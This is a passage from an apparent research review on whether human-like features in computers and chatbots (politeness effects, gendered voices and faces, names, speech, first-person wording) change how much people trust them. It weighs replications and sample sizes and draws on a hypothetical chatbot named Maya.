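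The voice experiments grew out of a study of text. In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) gave 48 people a computer that used dominant or submissive wording, to test whether users prefer a computer with a personality like their own. Nass and Lee later tested the same idea on a book-buying website, using synthetic voices that sounded extroverted or introverted. People preferred the voice that matched their own personality, and also thought better of the book reviews it read and of the reviewer.

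Thinking better of a review is closer to trust than thinking better of a computer's manners, but it doesn't show that anyone would act on the review. Matching a voice to a user is also different from making a system more human, since both voices were equally synthetic and neither was better for everybody. If the finding applies to Maya, a cheerful greeting could attract one user and put off another.

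### The repetitions

Heyselaar's 2023 study was the first direct replication of the politeness experiment, nearly thirty years after the original appeared. It used the original scripts, facts and test on a modern desktop computer, with 132 people at Radboud University in the Netherlands. After being taught by a computer, 74 people rated it on that same computer and 58 rated it on an identical one in the next room. Both groups gave it an average rating of 5.7 (d = −0.03), and their ratings varied by about the same amount (2.2 and 2.1).

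By then several teams had run conceptual replications, which tested the idea with other technology. Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) used humanoid robots, Carolus and colleagues used smartphones, Hoffmann and colleagues used a life-sized animated man called MAX, and Karr-Wisniewski and Prietula used websites. Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger, who study survey methods, added pictures and voices to questionnaires to see whether people would present themselves more favorably.

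| Repetition | Technology | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heyselaar | Desktop computer | 132 | No difference between same and different computer (d = −0.03) |
| Leichtmann and Nitsch | Humanoid robot | 107 | No significant difference in liking or in the rated quality of the conversation |
| Carolus and colleagues | Smartphone | 108 | No significant difference between same and different phone; lower ratings when people answered on their own phone (d = 0.57) |
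| Hoffmann and colleagues | Animated agent | 63 | Higher ratings to the agent's face on one scale of four, competence (d = 0.66) |
| Karr-Wisniewski and Prietula | Websites on two computers | 72 | No significant effect of changing computer; a difference between websites (d = 0.49) |
| Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger | Web and telephone surveys | Over 1,000 in each of three studies | One significant effect, very small |

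The robot result is the most surprising of these, because the robot had so many more human features than the Stanford computer. A hidden operator made it speak, gesture, nod, ask students whether they had a pet, and say that it planned to paint the laboratory's walls glitter-pink. After about a minute and a half, the same robot, a different robot or a tablet asked the student to rate the conversation. Students who answered the tablet gave slightly higher ratings than those who answered the robot they had talked to, at 4.36 against 4.16 out of 5. Politeness would have made the ratings given to the robot higher, though the difference wasn't significant. Leichtmann and Nitsch point out that the chat may have been too short and harmless for anyone to need a white lie.

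Hoffmann and colleagues compared ratings given to MAX with ratings on a questionnaire in the same room and on another outside it, using four scales each time. Only one of the eight comparisons was significant, on the scale closest to trust in competence. This may be a partial success, but if there were no effect and the eight comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be about a third.

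The website result suggests that people may be polite to the site they are using rather than to the device they view it on. This matters for chatbots because someone may talk to Maya on both a phone and a laptop.

Survey researchers had a practical interest in this question because people are often thought to be franker with a computer than with a human interviewer. Tourangeau (2001) reviewed claims that even the words on a screen could revive respondents' wish to make a good impression. The three studies that followed were by far the largest tests of that idea, and they found almost no effect. However, they measured how people described themselves, not how they rated the computer.

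The other Stanford experiments have been repeated less often. In *I'd Like to Introduce You to My Desktop*, Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues (2012) tested again whether people return a computer's favours. A computer helped students with the desert problem, either well or badly. The helpful version appeared to search all 647 entries in a database, offered relevant facts and gave the student a score of 47 out of 50. The unhelpful one searched 89 entries, offered trivia about the history of flashlights and gave a score of 13. The computer then asked for help with ranking colours. Among the 54 students in the analysis, those with the helpful computer did not help it significantly more than the others helped theirs.

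This is weaker evidence against the original than it appears. Gerritsen and colleagues had no group that moved to a different computer, so they could not repeat the comparison that produced the original's 11.0 and 5.9. They also excluded seven of their 61 students as outliers for doing so many favours, although those students' behaviour most needs explaining. That left 24 students with the helpful computer and 30 with the unhelpful one. With groups of that size, a difference had to be about d = 0.55 or larger to be significant.

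Johnson and Gardner's follow-up to the 1996 teammate study tried to fix a fault in the original. Experiments on human groups nearly always involve a rival group, but the original "blue team" had none, so Johnson and Gardner added a red team. Their first analysis, of all 60 students, found no significant effects. They then split the sample by experience, because an earlier study had suggested it mattered, and found that experienced users moved away from a computer teammate's advice. Chiasson (2004), a thesis at the University of Saskatchewan, tested praise, team formation and politeness with children and found little evidence that they had the expected effects.

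Some repetitions have worked. Heyselaar lists studies in which people treated a voice-activated car navigation system, Alexa and a lost robot socially. In Japan, participants returned a computer's favour to a second computer only if it was the same brand as the first. Results for social responses are therefore mixed overall, and poor for politeness.

### What ten people per group can show

Part of the trouble lies in the size of the original groups. Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. With two groups of ten, that requires a t statistic of at least 2.10. For two groups of n people, d equals t multiplied by √(2/n), so the smallest difference that can reach significance is

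d = 2.10 × √(2/10) ≈ 0.94

This is larger than the conventional threshold for a large effect. A smaller true effect can reach significance only if chance inflates the measured effect. Suppose people really do rate a computer a little more kindly when they give the rating on that same computer, with a true effect of d = 0.5. An experiment with ten people per group would detect this about 18% of the time, and whenever it did, the measured effect would be nearly twice the true size or more. The other 82% of experiments would find nothing significant, and many would never be published, so journal readers would see mostly the exaggerated results.

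Leichtmann and Nitsch estimate the effects in the two Stanford politeness experiments at between d = 1.07 and d = 2.06, whereas a typical effect in social psychology is about d = 0.4. The lowest Stanford estimate has a 95% confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) from about 0.1 to 2.0, so the true effect could be barely noticeable or very large.

The interval for Heyselaar's result runs from about −0.38 to 0.32, which rules out anything near the original estimates but not a small effect. An experiment of this size would detect a true effect of 0.2 only about one time in five, and a reliable test would need nearly 400 people in each group. Most of the conceptual replications are even less conclusive. In the robot study, people rated how much they liked a robot, and either that robot or another one asked for the rating. The interval for how much more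 they liked the robot when it asked for the rating itself runs from −0.07 to 0.88. Leichtmann and Nitsch had planned for a medium to large effect, and say they would have needed 222 people to look for a typical one.

*Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026) describes a near-replication of an earlier chatbot experiment on conversational wording. The near-replication reproduced some of the results, but the effects were generally smaller, as has also happened with experiments on 1990s computers.

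### Why the effect may have disappeared

The simplest explanation is that the politeness effect never existed or was always small. Chance alone is unlikely to account for the Stanford results, because the team found significant differences in two experiments, against both comparison groups. But small samples and a preference for publishing positive results could have made a slight tendency look striking. The large surveys also suggest that the effect is absent or small, and small samples can't explain their results.

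Heyselaar instead prefers the explanation that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. The original students used computers every day, but mostly for email and word processing, and few of them had probably used one that commented on their performance. Heyselaar cites robot tutors that had lost their advantage over ordinary teaching after three weeks, and a chatbot "friend" that people liked less with every conversation. If novelty explains the original results, the evolutionary argument is hard to sustain, since an evolved response should not disappear within thirty years.

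There are also reasons to doubt the novelty explanation. Heyselaar sorts past successes and failures by whether the technology was new at the time, but the sorting looks convenient. Heyselaar counts a text chatbot as familiar in 2003 but a talking navigation system as new in 2005, and robots as new in 2016 but familiar by 2021. Leichtmann and Nitsch found no politeness effect among 107 students, though only five had ever taken part in a robot experiment. If novelty explained the effect, experienced users should also respond less, but in Johnson, Gardner and Wiles's experiment they were the ones who responded to flattery.

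Heyselaar also suggests that people in 2022 may have been polite to both computers, because participants used to cloud services may have assumed that the first computer would see whatever they typed into the second. Consistent with this, both of Heyselaar's groups gave ratings of 5.7, close to the 5.6 that Stanford students gave when they answered on the computer they were rating and well above the 4.5 they gave when they answered elsewhere. But Dutch students in 2022 may have liked the program more than Californians did in the 1990s. The paper questionnaire could have helped to separate these explanations, because participants would not expect a computer to read a sheet of paper in another room. Heyselaar left that group out, reasoning that people might answer differently on paper for unrelated reasons.

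On current evidence, the most likely of the three explanations seems to be that the original effect was exaggerated, mainly because this would explain the weak results with robots, animated agents and surveys as well as the one with desktops. Novelty may have added to the effect. A proper test of that would follow the same people from their first week with a new kind of system until it became routine.

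### Politeness towards language models

A null result with a desktop computer that calls itself "this computer" doesn't settle how people treat a chatbot like Maya, which has a name and answers whatever the user types. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) notes that the Stanford experiments typically involved a single session with a machine that followed fixed rules, whereas current chatbots can be personalised and carry information between exchanges. But a name and a voice may not bring the politeness effect back, since a talking robot and an animated man produced little of it.

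No one seems to have published the obvious experiment yet, in which a language model would tutor people who then rate its teaching to the same model, to a different one or on a paper form. Research from 2025 and 2026 looks instead at how courteously people word their messages, which is a different kind of politeness. Someone can type "fix this" to a chatbot and still hesitate to rate it badly when it asks for a rating.

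*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified 250,000 conversations by the user's tone and found that 81.5% were blunt, meaning that users gave terse commands and didn't acknowledge the answers. Another 11.6% were neutral, 5.6% polite, 0.9% rude and 0.4% deferential. The polite share is low given that wording such as "please" or "thank you" was enough to suggest politeness. The figures fit the idea that people have learned a separate script for machines, but don't establish it, because there is no matching count of how people write to a colleague when they want something done.

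In *Mind your manners*, Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn (2025) compared AI with human partners in an experiment with 1,684 people. According to the summary in *No Universal Courtesy* (2026), people's politeness declined faster over a session with an AI than with a person, and a human-like avatar slowed the decline. This is better evidence than the desktop studies provide that a human-like cue can change how people behave towards a chatbot. However, the experiment used a single unnamed model in mid-2024 and measured politeness, not trust. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) cites a similar 2023 finding that users softened their requests to people and were more direct and authoritative with AI.

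Voice may matter as well. *No Universal Courtesy* describes an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which 25 students used ChatGPT by voice and by text. They were more polite when speaking than when typing, and rated ChatGPT as more conscious when they talked to it. The result is only suggestive because the students were few and all from one university. People may also say "please" aloud more readily than they type it, whoever they are addressing.

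Thanking a chatbot could even affect what people think of an answer they have already read. *Is It Good to Say "Thank You" to ChatGPT?* describes an experiment in which a chat program offered some users a ready-made message of thanks to send, others a plain acknowledgement, and the rest nothing. Users who sent the thanks reported that the chatbot had followed their instructions and made an effort. The thanks can't have improved the answer, because it was already on the screen. A man who thanks Maya might similarly come to think better of its reply about ibuprofen, but the experiment measured perceived effort and obedience, and he needs to know whether the reply is correct.

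## Experiments on gendered voices, names and faces

Anyone who gives a chatbot a voice has to decide whether it will sound like a man, a woman or something in between, and giving it a name or a face usually involves the same choice. If people apply gender stereotypes to machines, as the Stanford researchers argued, this choice could affect how much users believe a chatbot.

### The 1997 tutoring experiment and its replication

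Nass, Moon and Green (1997) had 40 people use computers that spoke with a male or a female voice. They removed every other suggestion of gender and did not mislead anyone about where the voices came from. They tested three gender stereotypes, and people applied all three to the computers. In the best-known result, people rated a female-voiced computer tutor as more knowledgeable about love and relationships, and a male-voiced one as more knowledgeable about computers and technology.

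Rating how much a tutor knows is close to rating trust in its competence, so this experiment bears on trust more directly than the one on politeness. But participants had nothing to lose if the tutor was wrong. Every computer also had a gendered voice, so the results can't show whether people trust a computer with such a voice more than one without it. A stereotype about subjects mostly shifts trust from one subject to another, because people trust a female voice less on technology and more on relationships. A company whose assistant answers questions on all subjects might see no overall change.

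The sample was also small. If half of the 40 people heard each voice, only a difference of about d = 0.64 or larger between the voices would have been significant.

Jones and Zellou's 2024 paper *Voice accentedness, but not gender, affects social responses to a computer tutor* reports an attempted conceptual replication with an app-like tutor called TutorBot. The tutor used four commercial Amazon voices, one male and one female in each of two accents, standard American and Castilian Spanish. The participants were 85 undergraduates in California, all native speakers of American English. Each took one session on love and relationships and one on computers and technology, with a male voice in one and a female voice in the other. Each student heard only one accent.

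In each session TutorBot read out ten facts, for example that eye contact can enhance empathy, while the words appeared on the screen. The students then had to say which of ten written statements they had just heard, and rated TutorBot's competence, knowledge, helpfulness and likability from 0 to 100.

Neither the gender of the voice nor the match between gender and subject made a significant difference to what students remembered or to any of the four ratings. Students rated the American-accented voices as more competent, knowledgeable and helpful than the Spanish-accented ones, though not significantly more likable. They remembered about as much from either accent, so the lower ratings probably don't reflect trouble understanding the Spanish-accented voices.

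The accent result helps in interpreting the gender result because it shows that these students were paying attention to the voice and that the ratings could reveal a bias. However, the study used only one voice for each combination of gender and accent, so some of the accent difference may come from those particular voices.

The replication doesn't rule out a modest stereotype. Ratings of competence and helpfulness leaned towards the 1997 pattern, with the female voice doing relatively better on love and relationships. Neither leaning was statistically significant, as chance alone would produce ones at least that large about 11% and 8% of the time, respectively. Ratings of knowledge, the measure closest to the original finding, showed no sign of the pattern. Jones and Zellou suggest that gender norms may have changed since the 1990s, but note that other recent experiments still find effects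 of voice gender.

### Four predictions

Those other experiments test several different ideas about gender and trust. Suppose the man with the sore back could hear the same answer about ibuprofen from Maya or from a male-voiced version called Max. The main predictions are:

- Male voices sound competent and female voices sound warm. He should be readier to believe Max about the drugs, and should find Maya kinder.
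- Trust rises when the gender fits the role. The result should depend on whether he pictures the person who gives such advice as a man or a woman.
- People trust their own gender more. He should prefer Max, and his wife should prefer Maya.
- Gender makes no difference to trust. He should believe or doubt the answer for other reasons.

### Competence and warmth

Psychologists often sort stereotypes by warmth, which concerns a person's intentions, and competence, which concerns the ability to carry them out. These correspond roughly to trust in goodwill and trust in competence. Traditional stereotypes assign warmth to women and competence to men, and a 2020 experiment by Ernst and Herm-Stapelberg found the same pattern with voice assistants. According to Jones and Zellou, participants rated a female-voiced assistant as more likable but less competent than a male-voiced one.

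Mothers in China, by contrast, rated a female AI voice warmer and slightly more competent than a male one. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Research on the Impact of an AI Voice Assistant's Gender and Self-Disclosure*, simulated the calls that Chinese hospitals make to women after they give birth. An AI voice asked about the mother's health, the quality of her care and any unreasonable treatment by staff, and she briefly answered each part. The analysis covered 385 women who had given birth in the previous two years. On a seven-point scale, the female voice scored 5.78 for warmth against 5.49 for the male voice (about d = 0.4), and 5.90 against 5.77 for competence (about d = 0.2).

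The female voice's higher rating for warmth fits the traditional stereotype of women, but its higher rating for competence contradicts that stereotype. Sun and colleagues suggest that recent mothers may expect a woman to know more about childbirth. That is plausible, but the female voice matched both the topic and the listeners' gender, so the experiment can't show which match mattered.

Sun and colleagues asked the women how willing they were to disclose personal information. They didn't measure trust itself, but this measure comes closest, since someone who complains about hospital staff takes a risk. The gender of the voice had no significant direct effect on willingness to disclose. But women who found the assistant warmer or more competent tended to see more benefit in disclosing, and those who saw more benefit were more willing to disclose. These are correlations between answers on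 one questionnaire, so they don't show that changing the voice would get a hospital more candid answers.

Moradbakhti, Schreibelmayr and Mara (2022), in *Do Men Have No Need for "Feminist" Artificial Intelligence?*, tested gendered voices in banking, where a stereotype of male competence should be most likely to appear. They showed 282 people in Germany and Austria a two-minute video in which an AI "finance coach" introduced its services. They made the male voice by lowering the pitch of the female one, which kept speed and intonation nearly the same and so gave a better-controlled comparison than two unrelated voices would. They expected the male voice to seem more competent, but voice gender accounted for less than 1% of the variation in competence ratings and had no significant effect on whether people intended to use the coach.

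Experiments find fairly consistently that female voices seem warmer. On competence, which matters more for the man asking about ibuprofen, some experiments find that male voices have an advantage, while others find no difference or the opposite.

### Whether the gender fits the role

Role fit could explain some of these conflicts, because it predicts that the better voice will depend on the job. *The design of neutrality* (Reina, Guidi and Parlangeli, 2026) reviews several relevant experiments. In one by Tay and colleagues, 198 people in Singapore were more comfortable with the idea of a security robot if it looked masculine and a cleaning robot if it looked feminine, though this doesn't show that they would trust those robots more. Other researchers found that matching a robot's gender to its task sometimes makes it seem more competent, but Bryant and colleagues warned in 2020 that a match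 doesn't necessarily increase trust.

One experiment in the review closely matches the situation of the man on warfarin. Goodman and Mayhorn (2023) found that people rated female-sounding assistants as more trustworthy than male-sounding ones, particularly for critical health information such as instructions for taking medicine. This contradicts the simple prediction that male voices benefit from seeming more competent. The result is consistent with role fit if people associate that kind of help with nurses, but less so if they associate it with doctors. Researchers can use the theory to explain either result after the fact, unless they first ask participants which gender they associate with the job.

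People who do a job themselves may rely less on gender stereotypes about it. Reina and colleagues cite a study by Nomura and Suzuki in which people with stronger gender stereotypes were more likely to see female-looking robots as suited to caregiving or customer service. Nurses and counsellors relied less on gendered expectations. If that holds for chatbots, a well-chosen voice would sway a pharmacist less than a patient, who can't easily check the answer.

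A voice can also fit or break a gender stereotype through its manner. Moradbakhti and colleagues varied both the gender of their finance coach and how much initiative it took. The deferential version offered to help manage savings if the customer connected an account. The more independent version said it would connect to the account itself and take care of everything. Participants then rated how far using the coach would satisfy their need for autonomy, meaning their wish to control their own affairs.

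Men rated the independent female coach 2.17 out of 5 for autonomy, the independent male coach 2.72 and the deferential female coach 2.96. The difference between the two female coaches was large (about d = 0.8). Women's ratings of the four versions didn't differ significantly. The men therefore seem to have objected to an independent manner mainly when the coach had a female voice.

Yet men's intention to use the coach didn't differ significantly between the versions. Moradbakhti and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which the deferential female voice increased men's sense of autonomy, which increased their intention to use the coach. But a sizeable overall effect of the voice on intention should have appeared in the direct comparison.

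Gender may also affect how harshly people judge a machine's mistakes. Reina and colleagues describe an experiment by Ye and colleagues in which people judged a robot that had failed to serve a customer properly in a simulated shop. Participants tended to penalise male robots more severely than female ones, especially when the robot looked more human. If people forgive a female-sounding assistant more easily, they may keep relying on it for longer after its mistakes have given them reason to stop.

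### The user's own gender

People often like others who resemble them, and several research teams have expected people to like machines that resemble them too. Earlier robot experiments had conflicting results. One by Eyssel and Hegel suggested that people trust robots of their own gender more, while one by Siegel and colleagues found that both men and women trusted robots of the opposite gender more.

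In *Effects of Robot Facial Characteristics and Gender in Persuasive Human-Robot Interaction*, Ghazali, Ham and colleagues (2018) tested the question with a behavioural measure as well as a questionnaire. Their 72 participants had to mix a drink for an alien by making ten choices, each with one right answer. A robot with a projected male or female face could advise them. Participants began with 20 credits. Each choice cost one credit if they made it alone and two if they asked the robot, and a right choice earned four. Asking was therefore worth the extra credit only if the robot's advice raised the chance of being right by more than 25 percentage points.

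Matching the robot's gender to the participant's made no significant difference. Average trust on the questionnaire was about 4.8 out of 7 in both cases, and people asked for help about equally often. With 36 people in each group, a difference smaller than about d = 0.47 would not have been significant, so a small preference is still possible.

The robot's expression did affect trust. Half of the participants had an adviser with upturned eyebrows and lips, and the rest had one with both turned down. People reported more trust in the adviser with the upturned features (5.29 against 4.38 out of 7) and asked it for help more often (5.3 times out of ten, against 4.3). They also found it much more attractive, which may partly explain the difference.

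Participants learned the right answers only after the game, so none of this extra trust was based on the quality of the advice. Their stated trust in the robot was only weakly correlated with how often they asked for its help (r = 0.15, not significant).

Ghazali and colleagues also report that a robot of the opposite gender provoked more reactance, which is resentment at being pushed into something, in this case by lines such as "Definitely, choose honey!" But the combined measure of reactance showed no effect of matching gender. Only one of its two parts, the number of negative thoughts people wrote down, showed an effect, and that result was borderline.

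In *Gender effect in human–machine communication* (2024), Ding, Guo and colleagues looked for signs of a preference in the brain activity of 31 students in China. They asked the students to imagine buying a friend a shirt online and consulting a chatbot about the size. The students saw pictures of "Lily" and "William", which the researchers had made by editing photographs of people's faces to look like robots. Electrodes on the scalp recorded changes in voltage during roughly the first fifth of a second after each face appeared.

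Female faces produced larger responses than male ones on two of the three measures. Women responded more strongly to female faces on those two measures, and men responded more strongly to male faces on the third. Ding and colleagues interpret these responses as signs of attention and, for one of them, emotion. The responses aren't evidence of trust, because people also pay attention to things they distrust, and Ding and colleagues say the response linked to emotion grows with negative feelings as well as positive ones.

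In a questionnaire afterwards, both male and female students said they would rather use the female chatbots, which contradicts the prediction that people prefer their own gender. But the students judged Lily and William from a few edited photographs, without seeing either chatbot answer a question about shirts.

The other experiments also give little reason to match a chatbot's gender to the user's. Moradbakhti and colleagues expected people to feel more connected to a finance coach of their own gender, but found no significant difference. They also describe an experiment with a chatbot that urged people to pay overdue debts, in which men were more easily persuaded by a female chatbot and women responded about equally to both. Single-session experiments can't show whether people become more dependent on an opposite-gender voice over weeks of use.

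### Cooperation with AI partners labelled by gender

A gender label affected behaviour more clearly in a game about trust in goodwill. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) had 402 people in the United Kingdom play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate ("go team") or defect ("go solo") without knowing the other's choice. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each player gains by defecting. Cooperating means relying on the other player, because someone who cooperates with a defector does worst of all.

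Participants saw an icon and a line of text identifying each partner as a human or an AI bot, and as female, male, non-binary or without a gender. They chose a move and predicted their partner's. The table shows how often participants cooperated.

| Partner's label | Human partner | AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 62.2% | 55.0% |
| Non-binary | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| No gender | 49.0% | 48.5% |
| Male | 39.1% | 40.3% |

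Gender labels changed cooperation with AI by nearly 15 percentage points, from 40.3% for bots labelled male to 55.0% for those labelled female. Across all labels, people cooperated with humans 50.7% of the time and with AI 47.8% of the time, but this difference was not significant. Earlier experiments found less cooperation with AI than with people, so Bazazi and colleagues suggest that the gender labels may have made the bots seem more human. They say that testing this would require a comparison with bots that have no gender cue. The bots labelled as having no gender don't provide this comparison, because mentioning a bot's gender identity may itself make it seem human.

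The predictions show how much of the difference came from trust. Among people facing a female partner, 58.6% cooperated, and 90.2% of those expected cooperation in return. Of the 41.4% who defected, 48.6% also expected the partner to cooperate. The total share who expected cooperation from a female partner, with humans and AI combined, was therefore

58.6% × 90.2% + 41.4% × 48.6% ≈ 73%

The same calculation gives about 66% for non-binary partners, 61% for partners with no gender and 40% for male partners. People far more often trusted a partner to cooperate when it was labelled female than when it was labelled male.

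But some people exploited partners they trusted, defecting when they expected the partner to cooperate. This happened in about 20% of games with female partners, compared with 11% of games with male ones. Exploitation also made up a larger share of defections against bots (41.1%) than against humans (29.9%), and the share was highest against female bots. Most people who defected against male partners did so because they expected the partner to defect too. According to the published summary, people distrusted male AI more than male humans, but in the detailed results this kind of distrust was most frequent with male humans.

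Women cooperated with bots labelled female 61% of the time and with bots labelled male 44% of the time. For men, the figures were 48% and 36%. Both sexes favoured the female label, which is further evidence against the idea that people trust their own gender more.

Bazazi and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to expect more cooperation from women than from men, because women cooperate more in such games. That argument doesn't apply to bots, because a bot's gender label gives no information about how its software plays.

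The experiment isolates gender better than most studies of machines with names and voices. One driving-simulator study, for example, gave a car a name, a gender and a voice together. But the experiment also leaves out almost everything else about a chatbot, since the bots didn't speak or give advice and each game lasted one round. A man might expect Maya to treat him well because it has a woman's name, yet still want to check its advice about a medicine such as ibuprofen with someone else.

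### Neutral voices and faces

If a voice's gender triggers stereotypes, one remedy is a genderless voice. Men's voices average roughly 100 to 120 hertz in pitch and women's 200 to 220, and listeners tend to find voices between about 145 and 165 hertz ambiguous. Resonances in the vocal tract also affect whether a voice sounds male or female, so changing the pitch alone may not be enough. The best-known attempt is Q, a synthetic voice that a group of organisations including Copenhagen Pride designed to sound genderless.

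*Gender Ambiguity in Voice-Based Assistants* (Mooshammer and Etzrodt, 2022) reports that about half of 4,500 people who rated the voice Q on a five-point scale found it ambiguous. The other half split evenly between hearing it as male and hearing it as female. Averaging the ratings would therefore make Q seem neutral, even though about half of the listeners heard a gender.

In one experiment, 343 people heard a male, female or ambiguous voice talk about a stereotypically male, female or neutral topic. On average, listeners rated the ambiguous voice as ambiguous, but individual ratings varied widely. Listeners who thought of the topic as more masculine or feminine tended to hear the voice that way too, and younger people tended to hear it as more male. Listeners' own gender and personal stereotypes made no difference.

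A neutral voice may not prevent stereotyping, because the topic also influences which gender people hear. An assistant that sounds ambiguous when it reads the weather may sound more like a woman when it gives advice about a baby. Text has a similar problem. Bazazi and colleagues cite research in which people typically thought of ChatGPT as male, but thought of it as female when the researchers emphasised abilities such as emotional support.

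How researchers ask about gender also affects the answer. Mooshammer and Etzrodt note that listeners usually assign an ambiguous human voice to a gender when they have to choose a category, but report ambiguity when they can mark a point on a scale. They also cite a study in which 20% of participants described Alexa as neutral or as something other than male or female, despite its female name and voice.

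Gender neutrality may have drawbacks. Reina and colleagues cite research suggesting that users can find gender-neutral chatbots more professional and less biased, but also impersonal or distant. In other work they describe, many users at first thought a non-binary voice was strange or unintelligent, while non-binary users were more likely to prefer it. Seeming distant could reduce trust in a chatbot's goodwill, and seeming unintelligent could reduce trust in its competence, but these are inferences from users' descriptions.

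Reina and colleagues also ran their own experiment on faces. They told 359 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Ireland that the team was developing a virtual assistant, and asked for opinions on nine computer-generated faces. Three looked masculine, three feminine and three neutral. About a third of the participants were men, a third women and a third non-binary. Most such studies include too few non-binary people to analyse.

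The gender of the face alone had no significant effect on how likable the assistant seemed, on the stereotypical traits people gave it, or on whether they wanted to interact with it. Non-binary participants rated all the faces lower than men and women did, although Reina and colleagues had expected them to favour the neutral ones. The differences between groups shrank considerably once the analysis accounted for participants' attitudes towards men and women, which suggests that they had more to do with the viewers than with the faces. Reina and colleagues conclude that designers should offer a variety of genders rather than search for a single neutral one.

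They didn't measure trust, and participants saw only still faces. The cooperation game did measure a kind of trust, and participants trusted bots labelled as having no gender less than female bots but more than male ones. On that evidence, removing a gender label might reduce trust in the goodwill of a female-presenting system and increase it for a male-presenting one.

### The dispute over female defaults

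Most voice assistants have been female. Mooshammer and Etzrodt cite a 2019 estimate that about 70% of them offered only a female voice. The same year UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published an influential criticism of this practice. It objected that an assistant takes orders, never complains and is always available, so giving it a woman's voice associates women with servility. According to Reina and colleagues, UNESCO also blamed the shortage of women developers for female personas that were submissive and tolerated abuse.

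This claim is about how people treat women, and it would be serious even if the voice had no effect on trust. To test it, researchers have to look for changes in how people treat women after using an assistant. Moradbakhti and colleagues describe one study that did this in a workplace setting. People who had used a female-voiced assistant expected help from female subordinates more quickly, penalised their mistakes more harshly and spoke to them more impersonally than with male subordinates. A male-voiced assistant did not have these effects. These results support the criticism more directly than reports of users insulting Siri and Alexa do, since people who insult an assistant may already have been abusive. But one study can't show how large or lasting the effect is across millions of households.

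Companies usually reply that customers prefer female voices. Some evidence supports this, including the students who would rather have asked Lily about shirt sizes. But Moradbakhti and colleagues cite an experiment with synthetic speech in which both men and women preferred a male voice and found it more persuasive. They also question whether a preference for female voices justifies making assistants female by default, since people may like a female assistant because they are used to women in that role.

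Even a strong preference for a gendered assistant, or attachment to one, would not show that people trust it more. Someone can be fond of a talking car or a kitchen speaker with a woman's name and still check its directions or oven temperatures. Preference and attachment may keep people using a product, which is a good commercial reason to want them.

The possible benefit to trust is also limited. Female labels increased cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and female voices seemed warmer to Chinese mothers, so a company that dropped its female default might lose some trust in its goodwill. The evidence that people would trust the accuracy of its answers less is much weaker, and comes mainly from the research on medicine instructions. Karpus, one of the researchers behind the cooperation experiment, described the choice as a dilemma in Trinity College Dublin's *Humans bring gender bias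 to their interactions with AI*, because human-like features can make people more cooperative with AI but can also carry over and reinforce existing gender biases. His experiment found both effects. People were more willing to cooperate with a bot that had a female label, but when they defected, they were more likely to be exploiting it.

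## Experiments on human-like language and design in chatbots

Besides gender, designers can give chatbots other human features, such as a voice, the use of "I", small talk and expressions of sympathy. Researchers have tested whether such features make people trust machines more, including in a well-known early experiment with a car.

### A car named Iris

In *The mind in the machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) put 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car. A second group had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and an experimenter followed a script explaining its features and what was about to happen. A third group had the same self-driving car, but the researchers named it Iris, referred to it as female and played recordings of a human voice reading nearly the same script.

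After a drive of about six minutes, participants answered eight questions about how much they trusted the car. On a second drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit them in a crash that was almost impossible to avoid. Waytz and colleagues recorded how much each driver's heart rate rose, and 42 students watched videos of the drivers and rated how startled they looked. The researchers reasoned that people who trusted the car would stay calmer.

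On a measure that combined the questionnaire with these physical reactions, people trusted Iris more than the unnamed self-driving car (d = 0.48). They also blamed Iris and its makers less for the crash (d = 0.44). But the difference in trust was clear only in the physical reactions (d = 0.68), and was not significant on the questionnaire alone. Staying calm in a crash is also an indirect sign of trust, since a pleasant voice might soothe a driver without convincing her that the car drives well.

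Even if the extra trust was real, the experiment can't show what caused it, because Iris's name, gender and voice were introduced together. Testing every combination of the three cues, each present or absent, would take eight (2 × 2 × 2) versions of the car. Waytz and colleagues had a more practical question. In Behavioral Scientist's *Q&A with Nicholas Epley Part 2*, Epley said that the research was done through a grant with General Motors and that carmakers wanted to know whether people would trust such vehicles.

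### Speech and the word "I"

Ten years later, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, varied two cues separately. Their 2,165 American participants clicked a button to put 20 ready-made questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking to what looked like a language model. Some participants only read the answers, while others also heard a synthetic female voice speak them. The answers were the same for everyone, except that each began either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

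People who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate. They also found the system slightly more human, by less than one point on a 25-point scale. The word "I" did not make the system seem more human. Neither cue changed how trustworthy people found the system overall or had a general effect on whether they said they would check the answers elsewhere.

So speech made people believe the answers more without making them trust the system more or plan to check it less. Cohn and colleagues asked about accuracy straight after each answer, which may explain why the effect appeared there but not in the overall rating. Hearing an answer while reading it could make it easier to take in, and people might then judge it more favourably, so human-likeness may not be the cause.

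Using "I" made answers about medication seem more accurate and less risky, but made answers about careers seem less accurate and riskier. The reason for this difference isn't obvious. With more than 43,000 ratings (2,165 people times 20 questions), very small differences can be statistically significant, so these effects may not matter much in practice. *Humanizing Machines* (2025), a review of human-like design, cites the experiment among its evidence that "I" and emotive language increase credibility and lower perceived risk. The experiment doesn't support such a general conclusion, because the effect of "I" reversed between topics.

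Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, report a similar pattern among 1,530 American adults. Speech consistently increased perceived human-likeness and accuracy, but the pronoun "I" had no general effect. The youngest group, aged 18 to 26, found the system less human and its answers less accurate than older people did. However, the cues affected all four generations similarly, so growing up with talking devices doesn't seem to have made people immune to them.

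The finding on "I" matters because chatbots use the word so often. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, used first-person pronouns far more often than it showed other human-like behaviours. A rule against "I" would therefore change a great deal of chatbot text, but the finding suggests it would have little effect on trust. Cohn and colleagues did not test statements such as "I was so worried about you", which claim much more about the chatbot than "Here's what I found" does.

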